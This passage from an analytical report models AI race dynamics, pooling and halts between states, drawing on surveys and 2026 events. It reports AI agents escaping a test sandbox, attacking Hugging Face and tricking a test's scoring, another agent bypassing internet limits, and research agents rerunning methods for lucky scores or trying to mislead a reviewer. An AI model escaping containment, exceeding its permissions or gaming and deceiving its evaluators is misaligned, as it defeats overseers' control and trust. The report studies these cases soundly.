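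States also invest less in safety if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, as a losing AI project's systems might if they escaped, because each state's precautions then partly benefit its rival. Safety can fall by up to 45% when neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally. A state is also less careful if its rival cares less about avoiding disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect autocracies to care less on average, and calculate that a democracy would choose less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. An American government that believed China was reckless would therefore have a reason to be less careful itself, whether or not the belief was true.

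### Why better safety methods can backfire

Stafford and colleagues show that risk compensation can cancel some of the reduction in r expected from safety research. When the most powerful version of a technology becomes safer, states become more willing to use it, so they give up part of the safety improvement for more power or speed.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. The risk from the most powerful version varies:

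- Above about 20%, both states wait while one is behind. If the laggard catches up at level 2, they deploy only the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the two states deploy the powerful version if they draw level.
- Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

Research that reduces the powerful version's risk from 21% to 16% therefore raises the overall chance of disaster. A state that switches from a cautious version with a 5% risk to a powerful one with a 16% risk more than triples the risk, even though the powerful version is safer than it used to be. Once both states use the powerful version anyway, further safety research lowers the overall risk.

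Risk compensation is a smaller problem between bitter enemies, who are already willing to deploy the most powerful version. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back partial improvements until they have made powerful versions much safer. AI researchers would find this rule hard to follow because they seldom know how much safer a method makes a system. A method that only seems to work would be worse than a partial improvement, because states would deploy a more powerful version without gaining any safety.

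Risk compensation weakens the case for sharing safety research between separate projects. Sharing may still be worthwhile, but the leader should expect it to lower r by less than the technical improvement alone would. Partners in a joint project would have no race to win, but they could still use the improvement to move faster and get medicines and growth sooner. Pooling would therefore reduce risk compensation without necessarily ending it.

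### Evidence from role-playing games

Nobody can run an experiment on governments racing to superintelligence, so the nearest substitute is *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Four teams usually play two governments, the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between capabilities and safety, and it can keep these choices secret. Teams work through a fixed tree of technologies that ends in advanced AI. When a team deploys advanced AI, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

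Companies nearly always raced each other. They spent much of the game persuading governments that safety mattered, but companies in a hurry to finish often ignored it until the last turns and then rushed to fill the gaps. In almost every game the facilitator offered the deploying team the option to delay for safety, and no team took it. Some games included an earlier pause, and these tended to end better. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, at least one of them usually cheated.

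Players portrayed companies as less responsible than either government, especially near the end of the game. They played China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and when China won, safety risks had often been reduced as far as the game allowed. This conflicts with Emery-Xu and colleagues' assumption about autocracies, but it is evidence only of how mostly Western players imagine China.

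Role-play is weak evidence about governments. A player who refuses to delay on the last turn gives up only a chance of winning the game, whereas a president would risk the country. The designers also wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so it is unsurprising that they did. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

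In at least 25 of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and many already knew about the danger of misaligned AI. Knowing this did not lead them to stop at the last step. The games are most useful as a warning that people who agree in principle about a risk may still refuse to delay when a race is close.

### What AI companies did in 2026

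Companies provide better evidence, because they have real money and systems at stake. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy for managing dangerous capabilities. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under version 3.0 it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

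This is close to the rule in *Racing to the precipice*, where a leader can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. Anthropic could reasonably argue that pausing alone would hand the lead to a less careful company and might make everyone less safe. Even so, this is an example of premise 2, because the presence of a competitor has changed what a safety-minded developer is willing to promise. It is less clear that it has changed what the company does. Weakening a pledge doesn't show that Anthropic skipped any tests, and in August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

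OpenAI's behaviour later in the year is evidence against a simple race to the bottom. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

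On 20 September, another agent got round limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, according to the report, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

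These decisions were costly, and OpenAI made them while competing closely with Anthropic. Under the formula in *Racing to the precipice*, a firm in such a close race would have taken almost no precautions, so that version of premise 2 looks wrong.

This evidence does not rule out the weaker claim that OpenAI is less careful than it would be without competitors. Nobody can observe OpenAI without rivals, but it might then have found the faults before its agents attacked anyone. OpenAI paused training in response to failures that had already happened. The shelved release is stronger evidence of caution, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had the model.

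OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product and a legal risk, so OpenAI would have borne much of the harm from releasing it. But if a loss of control ruined everyone, the developer would bear only part of the harm and get no second chance. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies will respond to visible faults that would hurt them, but weaker evidence about how they would handle the risk of a rare, shared catastrophe that tests might miss.

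### From firms to states

Governments differ from companies in ways that could make them either more or less careful about safety. They might be less careful mainly because they have more to lose. A company that comes second loses customers and perhaps its independence, while a state that comes second in the race to superintelligence might lose its sovereignty. Enmity, in the sense used in *Racing to the precipice*, is probably higher between America and China than between OpenAI and Anthropic. A government can also classify its accidents, and people harmed by a secret military programme would find it hard to sue.

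States have knowingly accepted such risks before. Stafford and colleagues mention that President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without asking him, although he knew that someone down the chain of command might do something foolish. They also cite more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, as the military moved quickly to new aircraft. The second example is less useful here because the United States was at war and bore most of the harm itself.

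But governments, unlike companies, can require tests of every developer in the country, pay for safety work that has no commercial value, and survive a year without revenue. China's record also gives some reason to doubt that an authoritarian state must be careless. In a profile by Schmidt Sciences, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says that China has achieved "a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, and often leads the world on such measures. However, these are mature industries where accidents are visible and harm the operator, and neither China nor the United States has to build a safe airliner before the other in order to survive. Ding's evidence shows that China can be careful with dangerous technology, but not how careful it would be in a race.

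The distinction between firms and states is partly artificial for now, because companies build the most advanced systems in both countries. In the *Intelligence Rising* games, governments usually competed by backing their own companies, and a real race of this kind would combine commercial pressure with national rivalry. Such a race seems more likely than not to make developers less careful, but how much less is very uncertain. The model in *Racing to the precipice* can give anything from no risk to almost certain disaster, depending on inputs that nobody has measured.

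An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave much of the race in place if American firms kept competing with each other at the frontier. But a government could remove some of the pressure to cut corners before pooling anything, by merging or restraining its own companies, and it wouldn't need its rival's agreement. In the model, with an enmity of 0.5 and every team's capabilities public, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. A real merger of domestic projects might reduce the risk by less, since companies from one country probably feel less enmity towards each other than towards a foreign rival.

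## How does the difficulty of alignment change the leader's choice?

Skipping safety work matters only if the work would have helped. It wouldn't help if alignment is so easy that a hurried developer gets it right anyway, or so close to impossible that even a careful one fails. The leader's motive to pool should therefore be strongest when the difficulty is between these extremes.

### An illustration with months of safety work

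The following illustration is original to this report. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is exp(−t/T), where t is the number of months developers spend on safety before deploying superintelligence, and T is the difficulty of alignment. One can think of T as the average number of months needed to find a solution, if every month of work had the same chance of success. After T months, there is still a 37% chance that nobody has found a solution.

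Suppose also that a race allows 3 months of safety work and pooling allows 12. Because the joint project has four times as long, its risk is the race risk raised to the fourth power. The table applies the payoff formula to both risks, with a share worth 0.5 and the other inputs from the earlier worked case (q = 0.8, m = 0 and D = 1).

| Difficulty (T) | Race risk | Joint risk | Value of going alone | Value of pooling | Best choice |
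|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 5% | almost 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | Going alone |
| 6 (middling) | 61% | 14% | −0.29 | 0.30 | Pooling |
| 24 (hard) | 88% | 61% | −0.79 | −0.41 | Halt |
| 120 (very hard) | 98% | 90% | −0.96 | −0.86 | Halt |

At T = 1, three months are nearly always enough, so pooling removes only five percentage points of risk, and the leader would want a share of 0.71 to give up its own project. At T = 6, the extra nine months cut the risk by 47 percentage points. Pooling is then better for the leader than going alone, whatever its share, and better than a halt if the share is worth more than 0.16.

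At T = 24, the joint project would still fail more often than not, and even the whole prize would not justify building, so a halt is best. If the rival refuses to halt, the leader still loses less by pooling than by racing. At T = 120, pooling's advantage over racing shrinks to 0.10 because both almost certainly end in catastrophe.

With these inputs, pooling is the best of the three choices when T is between about 1.7 and 11 months, which corresponds to a race risk of 17% to 76%. Greater fear of catastrophe lowers this range. If D is 9 instead of 1, pooling is best when the race risk is between 3% and 48%, so a leader this fearful would choose a halt at T = 6.

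What counts as middling also depends on the time available. If the leader were far enough ahead to spend nine months on safety without pooling, its race risk at T = 6 would be 22%, and going alone would be worth 0.40, more than the 0.30 from pooling. The case for pooling is strongest when a race leaves too little time to solve alignment but a joint project leaves enough.

The formula also assumes that more time always helps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). A leader might not accept this but still think it could be right. At T = 6, a halt is better than pooling if the leader sees more than about a 23% chance that a joint project would fail however long it worked.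 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends a halt that covers all the relevant companies and governments.

### Why a risk estimate is not enough

Two leaders can agree on the race risk, say 51%, and still make different choices. Suppose the first is sure that alignment is of medium difficulty, with T at 4.5. It expects a joint project to cut the risk to 7%, so it values pooling at 0.40 and going alone at −0.12.

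The second leader thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy (T = 1) or very hard (T = 120). It also values going alone at −0.12. But extra time would hardly help in either case, so the joint risk is 45% and pooling is worth −0.18. This leader wants a halt, and if it can't get one, it would rather go alone than pool.

So the leader needs estimates of both the risk and how much another nine months would reduce it. Experts have published many estimates of the risk but hardly any of that reduction.

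### When the leader and the rival disagree

Suppose the leader thinks alignment is moderately hard (T = 6) and the rival thinks it is easy (T = 1). The rival has a 20% chance of winning and otherwise values the outcomes as the leader does. The rival estimates that racing is worth 0.14 to it, a half share of a joint project 0.50, and a halt 0, so it would refuse a halt but agree to pool. A disagreement that would prevent a moratorium therefore need not prevent pooling, because a state that is behind has a selfish reason to want a share even if it isn't worried about misalignment.

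The partners would still disagree about the difficulty of alignment inside the project. A rival that thinks alignment is easy would see most of the twelve months as wasted. If the partners compromised and deployed after six months, the leader would estimate the risk at 37% and value pooling at −0.05, which is better than racing but worse than a halt.

If the leader is the optimist, it wants a share of 0.71. A rival that thinks T = 6 puts the value of racing at −0.53 and would accept almost any terms. The two can still make a deal, but the frightened side gets little from it, so a government has a reason to hide its fear while it negotiates.

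Without a deal, the most optimistic party tends to act first. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe several agents who want only the common good and can each take a step that affects all the others. If each relies on its own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group, because only one agent has to underestimate the harm. Armstrong (2016) begins *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* with a similar problem, the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

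Suppose an AI system is dangerous, and each of two governments has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If either can deploy it alone, the chance that at least one does is 19%. With five independent developers, it is 41%. If the two governments run a joint project and must both approve deployment, it is 1%. The real gain would be smaller, because governments that rely on the same tests are likely to make the same mistake. Requiring both approvals would also hold back safe systems more often.

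Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages agents from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, as they concede, history does not clearly support the principle. This is a fair objection to a general rule, since many people who acted without permission turned out to be right. It has less force for superintelligence, because societies have usually been able to recover from one person's mistake but could not recover from the kind of catastrophe at issue here. Unlike the altruists Bostrom and colleagues describe, real states also want to win, which gives them a further reason to act early.

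### Why a leader's warning may look self-serving

A worried leader could try to persuade its rival that alignment is hard, but it would want the rival to believe this even if it were false. At T = 1, going alone is worth 0.71 to the leader. If it could frighten the rival into giving up, it would be certain to win, have all the time it needed for safety, and get almost 1. A rival that understands this will discount the warning, and Chinese officials can apply the same reasoning to warnings from American officials.

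An offer to pool is more credible than a warning because a leader that privately thought alignment was easy would lose 0.21 by accepting a half share instead of racing. But a leader that doubted its lead might make the same offer. With only an even chance of winning, it would value going alone at 0.43 when T = 1, and would prefer half of a joint project even if it didn't fear misalignment. A call for a temporary halt is easier to distrust, because the leader would still be ahead when the halt ended.

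AI researchers face similar suspicion at home. In a video series by the non-profit Palisade Research, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, said "this is not a marketing stunt". His warning is more credible than those of companies that keep building AI, because he gave up his job. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks these companies exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop on their own, SMARTmania also reports.

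Many employees disagree with Irving about how easily a company could stop. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole field. A foreign government might take the statement more seriously than an official American warning, because the signatories were asking for limits on their own employers. But they asked only for the ability to slow down, which would have little effect on those employers until somebody used it.

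### What experts believe about the risk

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about extreme risks since 2016. In its fourth survey, it asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

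AI Impacts published these results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before this year's incidents. Only about 10% of the researchers it invited replied. It also thinks people at the leading companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where it looked for names.

If a leader took the median researcher's estimate of 10% as its risk of catastrophe in a race, a joint project would reduce that risk to 0.01% in the illustration. With a half share in the project, the leader would do better by pooling if catastrophe were more than about 2.2 times as bad as winning is good. A leader who accepts the 10% estimate could therefore choose either course, depending on how much it wants to win. The calculation assumes that extra time reduces risk as much as the formula implies, and AI Impacts did not ask researchers about a race between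 two states.

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking what more time would be worth. In a survey from May and June 2026, it asked a panel of AI experts for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
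|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters on both sides wrote that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which supports the idea that delay has some value. But in the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The gap between the rows therefore reflects the benefits of both more time and weaker systems. States that pooled development would gain time but still end up with the powerful system. The figures also include misuse and accidents, and a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity without any loss of control.

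The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed American national security professionals, who are closer to the people who would advise a leader. Of these, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10 million people by 2050. Yet 61% thought the probability was already at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them set that level below 5%. In the payoff formula, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would prefer a halt to a race that carried a 5% risk only if D were above 15.

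That would make them far more averse to catastrophe than the worked case assumes, and 10 million deaths is much less than the ruin of both states. But respondents ranked hostile misuse of AI as the most important threat, so they may not have had misalignment in mind. They also answered before the summer's incidents. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, supported the survey.

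Other surveys suggest that misalignment is only one of several dangers that worry experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose their three main concerns from a list of 24 risks for the years up to 2030. Only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power came second. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online survey in October of 103 researchers, who were also more concerned about how people will use AI than about losing control of it. Experts with these concerns could favour cooperation, but not because of premise 1, since a state can use a weapon against its rival without ruining itself.

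### Disagreement among researchers and developers

Individual researchers have given much higher figures than the survey medians. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Irving puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Williams's condition implies that he thinks slowing down would reduce the risk, though not by how much. If either figure were the race risk, the leader's best choice in the illustration would be pooling with D at 1 and a halt with D at 9.

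Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he said researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one, but that the risk from today's models was low. This was his personal view, not Anthropic's official assessment.

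Hubinger's judgment about today's models is compatible with his fear of future ones, because existing methods may work only while people can check what a system does. In that case, a leader could mistake success with present systems for evidence that T is low.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that another year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels could substantially reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. This is the claim that best fits the case for pooling, and it corresponds to alignment of middling difficulty in the illustration. But Amodei is calling for pacing, which his claim supports as much as it supports pooling.

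Sceptics question the estimates. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and predictions of extinction give critics little to test. Forecasters also can't estimate the risk as physicists usually would, by counting how often something has happened before. International Business Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

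Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could carry out one of the usual scenarios, in which it designs a virus. He told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that such a virus probably wouldn't work in the physical world. His objection is about what a misaligned system could do, not how hard alignment is, so a leader that agrees with him could expect frequent misalignment and still see a low race risk. But resting the whole decision on one scenario would be a mistake, since a superintelligence might find others.

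### What the 2026 incidents show

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to trick it.

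The agents were pursuing an aim that OpenAI did not intend, but OpenAI was able to contain them, so they met only half of the definition of misalignment. OpenAI was also testing the agents' ability to hack, which made an attack more likely than in ordinary use, although it had not intended them to attack that target.

Other laboratories' models have also escaped test environments and broken rules in recent months, but there has been no major case of AI intentionally harming people, according to TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). Together with the release that OpenAI shelved in September, these failures make it hard to believe that alignment is easy enough for companies to solve in the ordinary course of business. They are weaker evidence about whether it is moderately or very hard. Developers found the faults and could study them, which is how engineers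 make most technologies safer, but a superintelligent system might give no such warning, or give it too late.

The incidents have still changed opinions. Business Standard reports that Amodei saw little sense in slowing AI development in 2023, because models could not act coherently on their own, but now calls the situation "totally different". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. If they are right about the timing, the leader has less time for safety work, which raises the race risk even if alignment is no harder than it seemed.

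### Whether AI can speed up alignment research

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from AI systems that do alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned ten known failures, including deception, flattery and gaming a measure of success, to agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods, testing them on small models and sharing the results.

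For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

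Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents, whose result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. In a more important test, a somewhat weaker model trained a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, close to the released version's 72%. If each generation of AI could align the next in this way, alignment might be easy.

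However, the agents could improve only what Chen and colleagues could measure. Some dangerous failures may be too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, and others may appear only when an AI works for days. Testing a fix for those slower failures would take much longer than the 30 minutes of training that each method received. Alignment research might therefore fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts, and warn that an AI more intent on high scores might tamper with the tests.

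Even if automation works, its effect on the case for pooling depends on how hard alignment was to begin with. Suppose automation makes each month of safety work ten times as productive. A problem with T at 24 then behaves like one with T at 2.4, and the leader's best choice changes from a halt to pooling. If T is 6, it effectively falls to 0.6, and the best choice changes from pooling to going alone. Both results assume that a race still leaves three months for safety work. If the same tools also speed up capability research tenfold, that time shrinks by the same factor, and the leader's best choice stays what it was without automation.

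## Does a shared catastrophe deter states from racing?

In the payoff comparison, the leader could choose between a race, a joint project and a halt. A state that is already racing may not have all three options. If its rival will build superintelligence anyway, the state can only affect who finishes first. If a catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins, that risk gives the state no reason to slow down, however terrible the catastrophe would be. If the United States and China are in this position, premise 1 could be true without affecting what either does.

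### How the cost of catastrophe cancels

On the scale used earlier, finishing first is worth (1 − r) − rD to the leader, and finishing second is worth (1 − r)m − rD. The last term is the same in both, so it drops out when the leader compares them:

First minus second = (1 − r)(1 − m)

Suppose r is 20% and m is 0. If D is 1, finishing first is worth 0.6 and finishing second is worth −0.2. If D is 99, the values are −19 and −19.8. The leader's prospects are far worse when D is 99, but it still gains 0.8 by finishing first.

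In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan builds a model of two states around this result. The first state to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π its system is safe and it wins the prize; otherwise both states suffer the catastrophe. Longer safety research raises π along the same kind of curve as in the illustration with months of safety work.

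If the winner takes everything, a state does better by deploying than by letting its rival deploy once the prize exceeds I/π. But deploying is better than a world where nobody deploys only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is higher because that world avoids the danger. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A state in this region deploys a system that it expects to leave it worse off than if nobody deployed, because it would lose even more if its rival deployed first.

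For example, suppose deploying lowers a state's payoff by 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 10. The suicide region then covers prizes from 1.25 to 3.75. If the prize is 2, a state's expected payoff is −1.4 if it deploys and −2 if it lets its rival deploy. If a catastrophe instead lowers each state's payoff by 100, the region covers prizes from 1.25 to 26.25. A worse catastrophe therefore makes racing irrational for the two states together over a wider range of prizes, but it doesn't make either of them stop.

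Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently. A state that holds back from a nuclear first strike survives, so the full damage it would suffer from retaliation is a reason not to attack. In an AI race, a rival's accident can still destroy a state that holds back.

Tan also concludes that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race much by itself. This is too strong, because the probability of catastrophe, unlike its size, does not cancel out. Suppose an accident convinced both states that a system they had thought 80% safe was only 20% safe. The prize needed to justify deploying first would rise from 1.25 to 5, and the advantage of finishing first in the formula above would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The advantage would still be positive, so a state with low enough deployment costs would carry on. Tan places the present race between America and China inside the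 suicide region but does not estimate the prize or the costs that would put it there.

### What breaks the cancellation

The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the risk is the same whoever wins. Suppose the leader thinks its own system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30% chance. With m at 0, the advantage of finishing first is 0.8 + 0.1 × D. If D is 9, the advantage is 1.7, about twice what it was when the risks were equal. A larger catastrophe therefore gives the leader more reason to race.

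Tan calls the extra term the "saviour premium" and finds it in how Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have justified their companies' part in the race. Governments can reason the same way. If two states each believe they are the more careful one, both will hurry, although at least one must be wrong. If the leader instead thought its rival's system had only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, with D at 9 it would do slightly better by letting the rival win. A government would have to trust its main adversary's engineers more than its own to reach that conclusion.

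The cancellation also fails if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the rival builds alone and 20% if both states race. With an 80% chance of winning and m at 0, the leader gains 0.64 from staying in the race but loses 0.1 × D from the added risk. It should drop out if D is above 6.4, even though its rival would continue.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) examines this with a game in which two companies or countries each decide whether to let AI systems improve themselves. The results depend on the expected harm from a project and on whether the two projects' harms add together. Simple payoffs reproduce these results. Each party that goes ahead gains 1, and its project imposes the same expected harm on both.

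| Expected harm from a project | If a second project adds as much harm again | If a second project adds no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both gain by building | Both gain by building |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both gain by building |
| 1.5 | Neither wants to build | Stag hunt |

In the bottom row, a state whose rival builds gets −1.5 if it stays out. If it joins, it gets −2 when the harms add up and −0.5 when they don't. So a very frightened state stays out of a race that has already begun only if its own project would add to the harm. The paper puts the truth somewhere between the two columns, which seems right. If the first superintelligence could stop all others, a losing project would add little danger of its own, but its presence could still make the winner less careful.

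An agreement that binds both states removes the cancellation, because each then compares a race with a world where neither races. Tan suggests two other remedies. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To match both states' interests, the deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from a catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay. The scheme would also need an authority able to take money from a superpower.

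The other remedy is for the winner to share the prize. In the example above, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets at least 40% of the prize, or 49% if the loss from a catastrophe is 100. A joint project in which two states each hold half meets both thresholds.

### When a state would break an agreement

A binding agreement is of little use if the parties would rather break it. Suppose both states have halted development, and one secretly starts building alone. If its breakaway risk is b, breaking the halt is worth (1 − b) − bD, compared with 0 for keeping it. The state therefore has no reason to cheat if b is above 1/(1 + D), the threshold already given for a mutual halt.

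This threshold does not depend on q or m. If China is certain to keep to a halt, a hawk who dreads a Chinese victory has no more reason to break it than a dove does. Fear of defeat affects the decision only when a government doubts that its rival will comply.

But the breakaway risk may be much lower than the race risk, because a state that builds in secret while its rival keeps to the agreement can take its time. In the illustration where alignment takes six months on average, a race carries a 61% risk, but a state that cheated and spent twelve months on safety would face only 14%. With D at 1, a race is worth −0.29 and breaking the halt is worth 0.73. The danger may therefore be large enough to make both states want an agreement but too small to make them keep it. If discovery would restart the original race, a 71% chance of being discovered would be enough to deter cheating.

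The following extension to pooling is an original step, not a result from the published models. If pooling is worth V to a partner, leaving to build alone is worse than staying when:

b > (1 − V) / (1 + D)

In the worked case where pooling halves the risk to 10%, pooling with a half share is worth 0.35 when D is 1, so the threshold is 0.65 / 2, or 32.5%. The table compares this threshold with the one for a halt as D rises, with the share and the joint risk unchanged.

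| Catastrophe cost (D) | No reason to break a halt if b exceeds | No reason to leave the joint project if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32.5% |
| 9 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 99 | 1% | 10.5% |

When D is 1, pooling is more stable than a halt, because a state that leaves gives up something valuable. When D is 9 or 99, this project is worth less than a halt, and a partner has more reason to leave it than to break a halt. A government this afraid of catastrophe would presumably try to stop the project before considering building alone.

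The threshold also equals j + (1 − j)(1 − s)/(1 + D). It is higher than the joint risk unless the partner's share is worth as much as the whole prize. So a partner that could build alone as safely as the joint project would gain by leaving, no matter how bad a catastrophe would be.

Pooling might remove that difference, because a defector could leave with better technology. Suppose a state would run a 40% risk if it built alone with its own methods. It stays in the project, since 40% is above the 32.5% threshold. After several years in the common laboratory, it has learned the project's safety methods, and its risk from building alone falls to 25%. Leaving is now worth 0.50, compared with 0.35 for staying.

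But the partner left behind knows the same methods and could carry on building. The defector would then need at least an 80% chance of finishing first for leaving to be worthwhile, even if the new race added no danger. Equal access to the technology therefore gives some protection against betrayal. The worst arrangement would have a single partner host the computers and employ most of the scientists.

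### The trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about deterrence than Tan, partly because they consider other dangers besides loss of control. They think a race could also start a war and could destroy democracy in the state that won the race.

A race to superintelligence could start a war before anyone had built it. If such a system could defeat a nuclear power, a state that saw its rival about to build one would have reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories first. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. An American project could avoid this danger in three cases, each with its own problem. If adversaries had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, the United States would have no reason to race. If they had noticed, it could try to hide how close it was, but such a large project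 is unlikely to stay hidden. If China thought it could still win, the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

Unlike loss of control, these additional dangers do not cancel out, because an attack on data centres falls first on the state that is about to finish, and a coup made possible by superintelligence falls on the state that has won. A leader can reduce both by not finishing first. This gives Katzke and Futerman a better argument for restraint than loss of control alone would, but it is more about war and dictatorship than about misalignment.

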